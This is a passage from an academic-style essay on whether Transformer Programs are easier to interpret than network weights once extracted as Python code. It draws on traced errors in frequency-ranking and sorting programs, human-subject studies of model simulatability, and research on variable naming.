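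One reply to Bushnaq defends the full description. It argues that if the scholar already knew that sparks ignite gasoline and that burning gas expands, a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion would eventually show that such a machine can move. The only step left would be "fitting the explanation into their head all at once". This seems right, but the dispute is about that last step. A complete account can convince people that a machine works without helping them understand how it works.

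### Tracing one wrong answer

In the frequency-ranking task, the program has to list each different symbol once, starting with the most common and breaking ties by first appearance. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] the right answer is [4, 3, 1], because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The first of the two programs returns [4, 4, 1].

Lee and colleagues traced the second symbol of this answer through the code. One head in the first layer counts symbols, and its rule says that at positions 1 and 2 it should count the 4s. It finds four of them, which is correct. The count's weight in the classifier is about −2.146 for the answer 3 and −0.361 for the answer 4, so the count takes much more away from 3:

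| Score at the second position | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution of the count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would be ahead of 4 by 0.097. The count shifts the difference by 7.139 in favor of 4, so the program returns 4 a second time.

The rule for this head also suggests why the count is a problem. The rule gives the same number at positions 1 and 2, and the classifier uses the same weights at both, so the number favors 4 over 3 by 7.139 each time. This helps at position 1, where 4 is the right answer. At position 2, some other part of the program has to cancel it out, and on this input the other parts fall far short.

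This is an unusually good explanation of one answer. A person can check the rule, the count, the weights and the totals, and the numbers add up. Many explanations of individual predictions are much less reliable. For example, Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, may look very different after a single pixel changes.

The figure of 15.894 combines the contributions of almost 100 other variables, and the trace doesn't show what they do. Attributing the error to this count is also partly a choice. The final gap between the two answers is 7.043, so any other variable that favored 4 over 3 by more than that would explain the error equally well. Lee and colleagues also caution that subtracting the count from the final score isn't the same as removing the head from the program, because later components may use the count too.

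The second program, trained with more examples and many more ties, gets the same input wrong differently, returning [4, 1, 1]. A head correctly counts two 3s, but for each 3 counted, the classifier lowers the score for the answer 3 by about 4.064 and raises the score for the answer 1 by about 1.071. This changes the scores from 17.165 for 3 and 11.629 for 1 to 9.036 and 13.771, so the program chooses 1.

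In this program, every extra 3 the head counts is evidence against answering 3. The weight makes no sense as a strength of association. It might make sense together with the variables that had raised the score for 3 to 17.165, much as the effect of vaccination in Lipton's example depends on what else is in the model. "Count the 3s" clearly describes the head, but the program isn't decomposable if nobody can give a similar description of the weight.

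### From one answer to the next

Lee and colleagues could explain these errors in detail without recovering either program's ranking algorithm. Suppose someone who has followed the first trace removes the last 4 from the input. The right answer is still [4, 3, 1]. The head now counts three 4s, so it favors 4 over 3 by about 5.35 instead of 7.14. But the other variables may change too, and the first trace doesn't show how, so the person has to trace the new input from the beginning. Someone who knew the algorithm could predict what the program would do, or at least what kind of mistake to expect.

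This is close to Creel's objection that one path can't stand in for the whole program. Tracing many inputs would help only if the traces had something in common that a person could state. With seven positions and six symbols, there are 279,936 full-length inputs, plus the shorter ones.

A more practical standard of understanding might be reasonable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends partly on what a person wants to use it for. A rough account may be enough for a crude intervention, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more precise one. An engineer might be satisfied with knowing where a program fails and how to fix it.

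Reading the code can help with this. Lee and colleagues used it to work out why their counting program couldn't answer 7, and then changed the training data accordingly. Reading the code was less useful for frequency ranking. An earlier analysis of wrong answers had shown that ties were a common problem, so they added examples with ties and examined the code only afterwards. The share of complete answers that were right rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but understanding the code didn't produce this improvement. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the later one comes from the soft model on a test set with more ties, and the researchers also used more data and a larger model.

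Someone could try to use the trace to repair the first program directly by editing a single number. Based on the published scores, changing the count's weight for the answer 3 from −2.146 to −0.361 would raise the total for 3 to about 14.449, just above the 14.353 for 4, and make the second symbol right. But the classifier uses the same weight at position 1, where the edit would also raise the score for 3 by 7.139, possibly enough to overtake 4, the right answer there. The edit would affect many other inputs too. Finding out whether it did more good than harm would require running the program on many inputs, which a person can do without understanding the code.

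Some philosophers would still say that the trace provides understanding. Creel reports that Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg think people understand a climate model when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. The trace does something like this for one failure. Creel replies that locating the source of a result may not explain it. For example, a political model might use a strong economy to predict that the governing party will be re-elected. The model identifies the important factor, but not how it affects people's votes. Similarly, the trace identifies the number that changed the answer from 3 to 4, but not what role that number plays in ranking.

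### Whether there is an algorithm to find

The programs may not follow any algorithm that a person could learn, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Creel discusses an idea that Paul Humphreys took from Marr, that some problems are solved by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". A program that worked this way would have no shorter description for a person to learn.

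The first program gets only 16.45% of complete answers right, so it doesn't contain a correct ranking algorithm, but it does contain recognizable pieces of one. In the examples that Lee and colleagues studied, both programs count correctly and go wrong when they turn the counts into an order. They might be summarized as counting symbols and then choosing what goes in each position using contributions from nearly 100 variables. Nobody has shown whether those contributions follow a simpler pattern. The restrictions on Transformer Programs don't force them to be this messy, because the researchers' handwritten program follows a plan that fits in a sentence.

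Larger models sometimes seem to work by voting. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models do simple arithmetic such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, one neuron becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. None of them calculates 158, but several each raise its score a little, and it ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

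They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule, then tested the types by switching neurons off. Switching off the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally reduced it less on other sums. They could also use the rules that applied to a particular sum to identify the neurons that mattered for it. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

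This is a real kind of understanding, and it passes the test of making a chosen change. It is less useful for predicting failures. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had suspected that it got some sums wrong because too few rules applied. They also found that the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model failed. This describes failures on average but doesn't provide an easy way to tell which sums the model will get wrong.

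If the frequency-ranking programs are also bags of heuristics, understanding them would mean knowing what types of rule they contain, how the votes combine, and which kinds of input tend to make the total wrong. A person could know all this and still have to run the program to get a particular answer. Bushnaq would probably find this kind of understanding disappointing. One commenter in the same thread doubts that language models have "key internal gears" and guesses that any short sketch of how they work would be mostly unilluminating. The commenter thinks a tremendously complex account might be illuminating to someone who fully understood it.

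*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), however, reports that separately trained transformers can share a compact internal structure that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. In six language models, for example, a single direction in the network's internal values governs whether a verb agrees with its subject. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) form a compact structure when they begin to generalize, then spread the same computation across many redundant parts as training continues. Someone who listed the parts at that stage might see a large collection of rules and miss the single method behind them. So even if an extracted program is long, that is not good evidence that it has no algorithm.

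Training data can also determine whether a network learns an algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) examines models that decide whether two points in a network of links are connected. A model of a given depth can only handle paths up to a certain length. When very few training examples exceeded that limit, a simplified one-layer transformer relied on a general algorithm and made perfect predictions on a type of link network it hadn't trained on. With too many such examples, models relied on heuristics instead. Whether a network has learned an algorithm therefore has to be checked case by case, and we can't generalize from two frequency-ranking programs to Transformer Programs in general.

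Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of neural networks, and the strong form extends this to all important behavior. They leave the arguments for the principle to future work. The main threat to the principle they discuss is "alien concepts", which a network uses but no person could understand.

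The frequency-ranking programs suggest a more mundane threat. The rules that Lee and colleagues traced use operations anyone can understand, such as counting the 4s, but a person can still get lost because there are so many rules and their effects depend on one another. The strong form of the conjecture allows people plenty of time, memory aids and concise explanations, but a program that was its own simplest description would have no concise explanation. The most anyone could understand might then be how it reaches individual answers, along with some statistics about its rules. It is too early to conclude this about the frequency-ranking programs, because following a few inputs through the code is not a thorough search for an algorithm.

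## Whether the code is easier to read than the weights

A person who can't find an algorithm in an extracted program may still learn more from it than from the network's weights. Friedman and colleagues argue that their programs are more interpretable than standard transformers, whose weights are thousands of decimal numbers. But a Transformer Program also has weights, and some of them are almost as easy to read as the Python. Whether the code is easier to read therefore depends on which weights it is compared with, and on which part of the network it describes.

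### An attention head as weights and as code

Friedman and colleagues compared their programs with ordinary transformers that kept 256 numbers at each position. If such a network has eight heads, each head normally has four 256-by-32 matrices, or 32,768 decimals. A reader can learn almost nothing from one of these decimals, because the 256 numbers at a position aren't separate variables. To find out whether a head copies the previous token, a person would have to multiply several matrices together or watch what the head does on many inputs.

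Bakalova and colleagues do this multiplication when they translate an ordinary transformer into D-RASP. They combine the weights of a first-layer head with the numbers that represent tokens and positions in the network. This gives four smaller tables, because the query and the key can each be a token or a position. In the token-by-token table, the entry in row a and column b shows how strongly a query of a matches a key of b. With eight tokens, the table has 64 entries. If the large ones lie on the diagonal, a person can see at a glance that each token matches most strongly with copies of itself. But the entries are still decimals, and the head still blends the values it retrieves. The number of tables also grows quickly in later layers, because a head there can take the outputs of earlier heads as input.

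A head in a hard Transformer Program is much simpler. Suppose *k* is 8 and a first-layer head chooses between `tokens` and `positions`. Each of its three reading matrices has 16 rows and 8 columns, and its predicate has 8 rows and 8 columns, for a total of 448 entries. Only 32 of them are 1, and the rest are 0. Someone who knows the design can read the predicate directly. For example, a 1 in the row for position 5 and the column for the symbol 4 means that the head matches position 5 with the symbol 4.

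The Python function for this head contains the same facts, with symbols and merged branches in place of rows and columns. This is convenient, but it helps the reader much less than having 32 ones instead of 32,768 decimals. Attention heads become readable mostly because of the constraints on training, and the translation into code mainly adds labels.

### A feed-forward layer as a table

The translation helps the reader more with feed-forward layers, because their weights are still ordinary decimals after training. When *k* is 8, a layer takes two inputs of 8 numbers each and outputs 8 numbers. If its hidden layer had 64 neurons, it would have 1,536 weights, and a person would need a large share of them to work out the output for one pair of inputs. The lookup table has 64 entries, and a person can read each one on its own.

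A third input would multiply the *k*² entries by *k*:

| Values per variable (*k*) | Entries with two inputs | Entries with three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

Friedman and colleagues set *k* to 8 for most of their small algorithmic tasks, 16 for checking brackets, 32 for labeling names in news text and 64 for classifying sentences.

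Tables whose inputs are counts can grow faster. In a sequence of eight tokens, a first-layer head can output a count from 0 to 8, so a table with two such inputs has up to 9² = 81 entries. A second-layer head can add eight of these counts to reach 64, which allows 65² = 4,225 entries. A third-layer head can reach 512, which allows 513² = 263,169. These are upper limits, because many combinations never occur.

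Some tables are harder to understand than others with the same number of entries. In a program for the double histogram task, one feed-forward layer reads how often a symbol occurs and outputs 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. The layer had learned to read the same variable for both of its inputs, so the converter could write the whole table as a short `if` statement. A reader can see immediately that the layer separates repeated symbols from the rest. Another table of the same size might have no pattern. Each entry would still be clear, but the reader would have to memorize the entries or keep looking them up.

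### The numbers outside the code

After the translation, the classifier's weights are still decimals, stored in a file separate from the Python. A variable with eight possible values adds 40 decimals if there are five possible answers.

Decimals aren't unreadable in themselves, since engineers understand plenty of numerical algorithms. The difficulty is that someone who reads only the Python can see what the program has computed but not what it does with the result. A good example is a counting program that Lee and colleagues trained on extra examples with large counts. It gets every input in its domain right, including the seven 4s that an earlier program got wrong. On that input, one head correctly counts seven 4s. A later head adds up the counts at all seven positions and gets 49. At the first position, the classifier then produces these scores:

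| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

A person reading the Python would find a variable equal to 7 and probably assume that the program outputs it. They would predict the right answer for the wrong reason. The count favors 6 over 7 by almost 16 points. The program answers 7 because the sum of the counts favors 7 by about 90 points, which outweighs both the count and everything else, which together favor 6 by about 77.

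### A sorting program of 300 lines

The Sort program in the 2023 paper shows how these parts look together. It has two layers with four attention heads each, gets more than 99% of output symbols right, and takes up about 300 lines without the classifier weights. (The best-performing Sort program was much longer, at 1,503 lines before pruning.)

In one of its first-layer heads, mentioned earlier, positions 1 and 2 look for a 1 and positions 3 to 6 look for a 4. A comment in the published listing describes this as looking for a 1 "early in the sequence" and a 4 late. "Early" describes the position that is looking, and the 1 can be anywhere, but a reader could easily think the head searches the early part of the sequence for a 1.

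If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for answering 1 at that position, and it does the same for 4. For the input 3, 1, 4, 0, the sorted answer is 0, 1, 3, 4, and the head has these effects:

| Output position | Head looks for and finds | Right answer | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Favors a wrong answer |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Favors the right answer |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Favors a wrong answer |
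| 4 | 4 | 4 | Favors the right answer |

The head's prediction is reasonable because the symbols run from 0 to 4, so a 1 usually belongs near the front. But it is wrong at half of the positions here, and other components have to outweigh it. Friedman and colleagues describe the program as using "a variety of heuristics".

The code makes some things easy to find out. Every variable has a single source, so a person can start from a wrong answer and trace which components contributed to it. Every value before the classifier is a symbol or a whole number, so a person can check each step without worrying about small numerical differences. Friedman and colleagues used a debugger to find two heads that work together, with one carrying a symbol from an early position to later ones and the other carrying a symbol from a late position to earlier ones. They also tallied which variables the heads read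 across many programs, and found that most of the first-layer heads that copy values use positions as both key and query. A person couldn't make this tally directly from an ordinary transformer's weights, because its heads read mixtures of variables.

None of this shows what a component is for. The debugger shows where the two heads move symbols, but a person still has to work out why that helps with sorting. A human-written program would usually make this clearer. In RASP, for example, a program can sort a sequence by counting, for each symbol, how many others are smaller, which gives that symbol's position. A reader can see the comparison and the count, and recognize the method.

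The restricted language may be part of the explanation, because an attention head in a Transformer Program can't easily test whether one value is smaller than another. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues wrote a three-layer sorting program within similar restrictions. Their program counts each symbol, adds up the counts in order, and uses a table to look up which symbol belongs at each position. A learned program could in principle use the same method, but nothing in training rewards a network for using a method that people can recognize.

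### As long as the Linux kernel

A program may be too long for anyone to read, even if every component is readable. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the forum user evhub (2019) attributed an optimistic view of this problem to Olah, who later constructed the absolute-value example described above. On this view, researchers would in effect run a compiler backwards to turn a neural network into code. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. evhub warned at the start that this was an interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believes.

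The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and no programmer knows all of them. Programmers can still understand and change it because they can study its parts separately. Someone can repair the code for a network card without knowing how the kernel manages memory. If the code for a neural network could be divided up in the same way, people might be able to understand it despite its length.

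The opposing view, which follows from the triviality argument, is that an exact program only restates the complete information researchers already have in the weights. Software engineers face a similar situation, since they can turn any compiled program into a list of elementary machine instructions. Each instruction is easy to understand, but working out what a large program does from the list can take a long time.

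Much of this dispute seems to be about why the kernel is readable. Its authors chose names, wrote comments and divided the code into modules so that other people could maintain it. An extracted program has no such authors. Lee and colleagues didn't recover the algorithms of the frequency-ranking programs, even though these programs are less than a thousandth of the kernel's length. Programmers routinely read human-written programs of about 2,000 lines, so length is probably not the main obstacle.

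This doesn't refute Olah's view. Olah had in mind code that people could understand, and researchers might have to do a lot of work to produce it. A mechanical translation skips that work. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guesses that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse engineer than a very complicated program like the Linux kernel, but suggests that interpretability may be "merely very hard but not impossible".

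### How well people can simulate a model

Researchers have tested how well people can follow other kinds of model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with three models with yes-or-no outputs: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum followed by a threshold) and a small neural network. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum, so anyone who could do arithmetic could complete them.

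Participants first worked out the model's answer for a given input. They then had to say what the answer would be after a small change to the input, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. Someone who guessed would be right half the time on each question.

| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
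| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression or the neural network. On the first question, the difference between the latter two could have been due to chance. On the second, the study found no clear evidence that people who had just worked through the neural network's whole calculation did better than guessing. This supports the earlier point that tracing one calculation may not help much with the next input.

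Following an extracted program's predicates and tables is like following the branches of the trees, while its classifier requires adding up many weighted numbers, as the worksheets did. The study's results suggest that people would find the predicates and tables easier, but this is uncertain because the trees also had a different layout and most of them required less work.

Slack and colleagues measured this work by counting the arithmetic and logical operations needed for each answer. In their example decision tree, an input that went through five branches took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees, although the abstract describes the fall more generally. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models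 that need more than 100 operations. They caution that only the neural networks in their study needed that many, so the type of model could be the cause.

The 300-line Sort program would probably exceed this limit. It has eight heads and eight positions, so a person has to apply a head 64 times. Each application takes at least two steps, looking up the rule and searching for a match, which makes 128 steps before any feed-forward layer or the classifier. The comparison is rough because Slack and colleagues counted smaller operations, but their definition would only raise the total.

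*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that people took longer with sets of if–then rules after almost any increase in complexity. Additional lines and newly defined concepts slowed them down much more than repeated variables did. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), used rules about recipes and medical treatment. Slack and colleagues summarize it as six experiments with 150 people each, in which more complex rules slowed people's answers but did not significantly affect accuracy.

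This is somewhat encouraging for extracted programs, since it suggests that patient readers can cope with more rules. But every component of an extracted program defines a new variable, and new variables were one of the two kinds of complexity that slowed people down most. A reader would have to keep track of 96 variables in each frequency-ranking program.

### When seeing the model doesn't help

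People don't always benefit from seeing how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. For each model, some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. The two models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all of the apartments, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

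In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, doing worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. The researchers had predicted the two-feature result but noticed the eight-feature result only afterwards, so the eight-feature result is a little less certain.

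The eight-feature formula described the model exactly and completely, and it was far shorter than any extracted program. Anyone with a calculator could have used it to get the right prediction. Most participants apparently didn't, and the extra numbers seem to have made their guesses worse. The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so programmers with a debugger might do much better. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a complete description helps people just because they could use it.

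The researchers also tested whether people would notice mistakes. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overestimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out apartments with unusual features, and the difference almost disappeared. They concluded that people who saw the formula had probably been overwhelmed with information and overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

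Someone looking for errors in an extracted program could have the same problem, since following hundreds of correct steps leaves little attention for judging whether the result makes sense. Lee and colleagues largely avoided this problem by finding wrong answers first and then reading the code to explain them.

Good results on one task may also not carry over to another. Earlier research had found that people were better at simulating models with fewer features, but *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. Similarly, an extracted program could be easier to simulate than the network's weights without making it easier to judge how well the network works.

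### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers look for measurements that a computer can make instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* for policies, which are rules for choosing actions in a game or for a simulated robot. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger neural networks. The small policies were decision trees, weighted sums or small neural networks.

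They then rewrote the policies in plain Python with every operation written out in order. A policy for driving a car up a hill, for example, became three weighted sums and a few comparisons to find the largest. For each policy, they measured the time needed to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one answer by hand, and the size of the code in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

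Before the policies were rewritten, those of the same type got almost the same measurements whatever their size, because the software libraries hid most of the work. Afterwards, trees were faster than neural networks, but a neural network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Which type was more readable therefore depended on whether someone wanted to understand one answer or the whole policy.

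Kohler and colleagues didn't test any readers themselves, but they present their measurements as adequate substitutes for simulatability, mainly because the results agree with earlier user studies and with the time needed to verify neural networks automatically. Neither measurement would distinguish a table with an obvious pattern from an equally long table without one, or a program with helpful variable names from one with arbitrary names of the same length. The measurements are better for ruling out programs that are too large than for showing that a small program is clear.

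### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people understand an extracted transformer program better than the corresponding weights. Friedman and colleagues support their claim with examples they worked through themselves, and Lee and colleagues also did their own tracing. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), which trains a neural network to translate the weights of compiled transformers back into RASP, suggests that such code could be more readable for people, but this too is untested.

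Researchers who work on decompilers, which turn compiled software back into source code, face a similar problem, and they do test their results on people. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) lists studies that measured how many tasks analysts solved with the recovered code, how long they took and how many errors they made. *dewolf* (2022), which presents a decompiler, argues that surveying users is the only way to measure an improvement in readability. Line counts, for example, can be misleading because a decompiler can shorten a program by packing several calculations into one long line that is harder to follow.

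A similar experiment with Transformer Programs should be feasible. One group could get the Python code, and another could get the hard model's matrices of zeros and ones with the rows and columns labeled. Both would also get the feed-forward tables and the classifier weights. Each group would try to predict outputs and to find an input on which the program fails. If the groups did about equally well, that would suggest that the programs are readable because of the constraints on training, and that writing them as Python adds little.

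## What the variables and table entries mean

Neither the Python code nor the labeled matrices would explain what the program's variables stand for, so both groups in that experiment would face the same difficulty. A person can see that a classifier reads `attn_0_3_outputs` without knowing what that variable represents. To find out, they have to work out how the program computes it and how later components use it. This sometimes leads to a short, clear answer, but there may not always be one.

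### Names that give a location

In the name `attn_0_3_outputs`, "attn" stands for attention, 0 for the first layer and 3 for the fourth head in that layer, since the numbering starts at 0.

The same variable name can therefore stand for different quantities in different programs. Both frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues traced have a variable called `num_attn_0_5_outputs`. At the position they traced, it holds the number of 4s in one program and the number of 3s in the other.

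People choose names differently. Friedman and colleagues give a short handwritten program for reversing a sequence, adapted from Weiss and colleagues, that would fit in a Transformer Program with two layers:

| Step | Handwritten name | Converter's name |
|---|---|---|
| Find the position of the end marker | `length` | `attn_0_0_outputs` |
| Subtract the current position from it | `targets` | `mlp_0_0_outputs` |
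| Copy the symbol at the resulting position | `output` | `attn_1_0_outputs` |

The steps are the same under either set of names, but with the converter's names the reader has to work out that the end marker's position matters because it gives the length of the sequence.

### A table that returns 13

One program in the 2023 paper checks whether round and curly brackets are balanced. At each position, it must classify the string so far as balanced, still able to become balanced, or already invalid. For example, "({)" is invalid because a round bracket closes a curly one.

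Three components of this program together detect such mismatches. A head in the first layer copies the previous symbol. A lookup table then reads the current symbol and the copied one, and returns 0, 4, 7 or 13. It returns 13 for the two mismatched pairs, "(}" and "{)". A head in the second layer looks for a position where the table returned 13 and copies that value, so that later positions have a record of the mismatch.

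In the string "({)}", the table returns 13 at the third symbol. At the fourth symbol, the second-layer head finds this 13 and copies it. The string can't become valid again, so the program needs this information at every later position.

The number 13 is arbitrary. Swapping it with 5 in the table, the later head's rule and the classifier weights would not change the program's answers. A person has to read both the table and the later head's rule to learn what 13 means. From the table alone, they could guess that it marks a mismatch but wouldn't know whether the rest of the program used it that way. If they read only the head's rule, they would see a search for 13 with no reason given. Reading both also shows that 13 has a slightly different meaning in each variable. In the table's output it means "there is a mismatch here", and in the head's output it means "there was a mismatch earlier".

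The other values are harder to describe. The table returns 0 for the matched pair "()", but also for ")(" and "}(", where a new bracket opens after another has closed. No obvious short description covers all three. The second-layer head also has an exception at position 3, where it searches for 4 instead of 13. The value 4 covers pairs such as "))" and "){". The label "finds an earlier mismatch" would therefore be correct for fifteen of the head's sixteen positions.

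Sometimes the classifier is the later component that explains a value. The double histogram table described earlier returns 0 for repeated symbols, and the classifier weights for 0 favor the answers 1 and 2 over larger ones. Friedman and colleagues explain that inputs have at most eight symbols, so if one symbol occurs many times, other symbols probably don't occur equally often. The value 0 means "this symbol is repeated" based on how the program computes it, and "the answer is probably small" based on its effect. Both descriptions are true, and a good name for the variable might have to combine them.

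### What type annotation recovers

The converter can work out the types of some variables (the kinds of value they hold) by tracing those variables back to `tokens`. This is why the code for the bracket program's lookup table lists pairs of brackets instead of pairs of numbers.

Type annotation stops at the table's output, a new variable with 16 possible values that the model learned how to use during training. Nothing earlier in the program provides symbols for these values, so a value such as 13 is shown only as a number. When a later head copies the table's output, the converter can determine that the two variables have the same type, but not what their values mean. Even where annotation works, it gives only part of the meaning. For example, it shows that the first head's output is a bracket, but not that it is the previous bracket.

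A more informative label might describe how a program uses a variable. The computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi proposed a set of these descriptions, called variable roles, for ordinary programs. For example, some variables accumulate values, and others keep the best candidate found so far. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) presents a method that assigns all eleven roles automatically and applies it to 126,926 files of ordinary code in five programming languages.

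Something similar should be possible for extracted programs, with roles such as "copied symbol", "count" and "sum of counts". But knowing a variable's role isn't enough to know its purpose. For example, "sum of counts" fits the variable that equals 49 in the counting program, but a reader couldn't learn from that label that the variable determines the answer.

### Ten thousand words in 32 groups

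The program that labels names in news text has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, too many to give each word its own value, so it represents each word with four variables that each have 32 possible values. Each variable therefore sorts the vocabulary into 32 groups, which are learned in training and contain about 312 words on average.

Friedman and colleagues list the most common words in some of the groups for one of these variables, `Var3`. The labels in the last column are only suggestions:

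| Value | Some of the most common words | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| V09 | Australia, France, Spain, England | Countries |
| V10 | Netherlands, Finland, countries, Kurdish | Countries and peoples |
| V06 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON | Cities in capitals, with an exception |
| V03 | at, In, Saturday, match | Prepositions, with exceptions |
| V05 | during, leader, quoted, manager, came | None obvious |
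| V07 | said, has, other, shares | None obvious |

Some of these groups are coherent, perhaps partly because training started from existing word representations in which similar words are already close together. But even "countries" is an incomplete label for V09, since it doesn't explain why Finland is in a different group from France. Each label is also based on only a few words from a group that may contain hundreds.

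V03, the preposition category mentioned earlier, shows why the exceptions matter. The program raises the score for "location" when `attn_0_3_outputs` shows that the preceding word is in this category. But "Saturday" and "match" are also in it, so they raise the score by the same amount as a preposition does. A person who relied on the label would expect the program to treat these words differently from prepositions.

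A program that sorts questions into topics has similar groups. One value of its first word variable covers "how", "when", "year", "people", "time" and "date", many of which suggest that the answer will be a number, but it also covers "are", "for" and "there". Looking at several variables together helps a little, since "when", "year", "time" and "date" also share a value of the second variable, which suggests a group of words about time. "When" and "date" share all four values, so the program can distinguish them only by their positions.

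### Whether every variable has a short meaning

Training doesn't favor groupings of words or inputs that people have names for, just as it doesn't favor methods that people recognize. Some useful groupings therefore probably have no name.

Most possible lookup tables can't have short descriptions. A table with two inputs of eight values each has 64 entries. If each entry can also take eight values, there are 8⁶⁴ possible tables, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, including meaningless ones. Even if every sequence described a different table, ten-word descriptions would cover fewer than one table in 10¹⁷.

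This shows that a small, discrete table isn't guaranteed to have a short description. Trained tables could still be easy to describe, because training doesn't choose them at random. For example, the "mismatch" value in the bracket table is easy to describe. Many entries may also cover combinations that never occur, which a description can ignore.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a related design called the Discrete Transformer. Its variables are single numbers, and each attention head copies a number from one position. The researchers test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number within a recent window. If one of these descriptions fits the head's behavior on test data closely enough, it becomes part of the program. For the feed-forward components, an automatic search finds a formula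 that fits their inputs and outputs, such as 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, so the reader doesn't need a table.

Some heads fit neither description. On the tasks studied, these heads had negligible effects or duplicated other variables, so leaving them unlabeled didn't change the final program's logic, and every head that mattered could be described briefly.

This might not hold for the programs discussed so far. In the 300-line Sort program, a head that searches for a 1 at some positions and a 4 at others does affect the answers, and it fits neither description. Zhang and colleagues also have a different goal, "abstract program recovery", which they contrast with the "faithful forward decompilation" of Transformer Programs. Their components are more readable partly because their final code approximates the network's behavior instead of reproducing every step exactly.

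### How much names help programmers

Even if a variable's meaning can be described in a few words, it isn't obvious how much a good name would help. Software engineers have tested this by changing the names in ordinary code.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions in Python and JavaScript. Each student had 75 minutes for 12 functions and could use only pencil and paper. The researchers prepared several versions of each function and showed each student only one of them:

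| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.46% |
| Meaningless names | 38.68% |
| Misleading names | 38.02% |
| Original names, disguised order of steps | 34.15% |
| Meaningless names, disguised order of steps | 31.09% |

Changing the names made little difference to accuracy. There were 600 answers, or about 120 per version, so a gap of two percentage points is only two or three answers and could easily be due to chance. But the students took longer on the altered functions, averaging about a minute more than the 140 seconds they spent on the originals.

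The experiment probably underestimates the value of names. Even in the original version, the researchers replaced the function's name with `myFunct`, so that a name like "bubblesort" couldn't give the answer away. Names also may not matter much for predicting an output, because a patient person can trace the steps without knowing what they are for. They might help more with recognizing an algorithm or predicting where it will fail, the tasks that readers of extracted programs have found difficult.

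### Adding names to decompiled code

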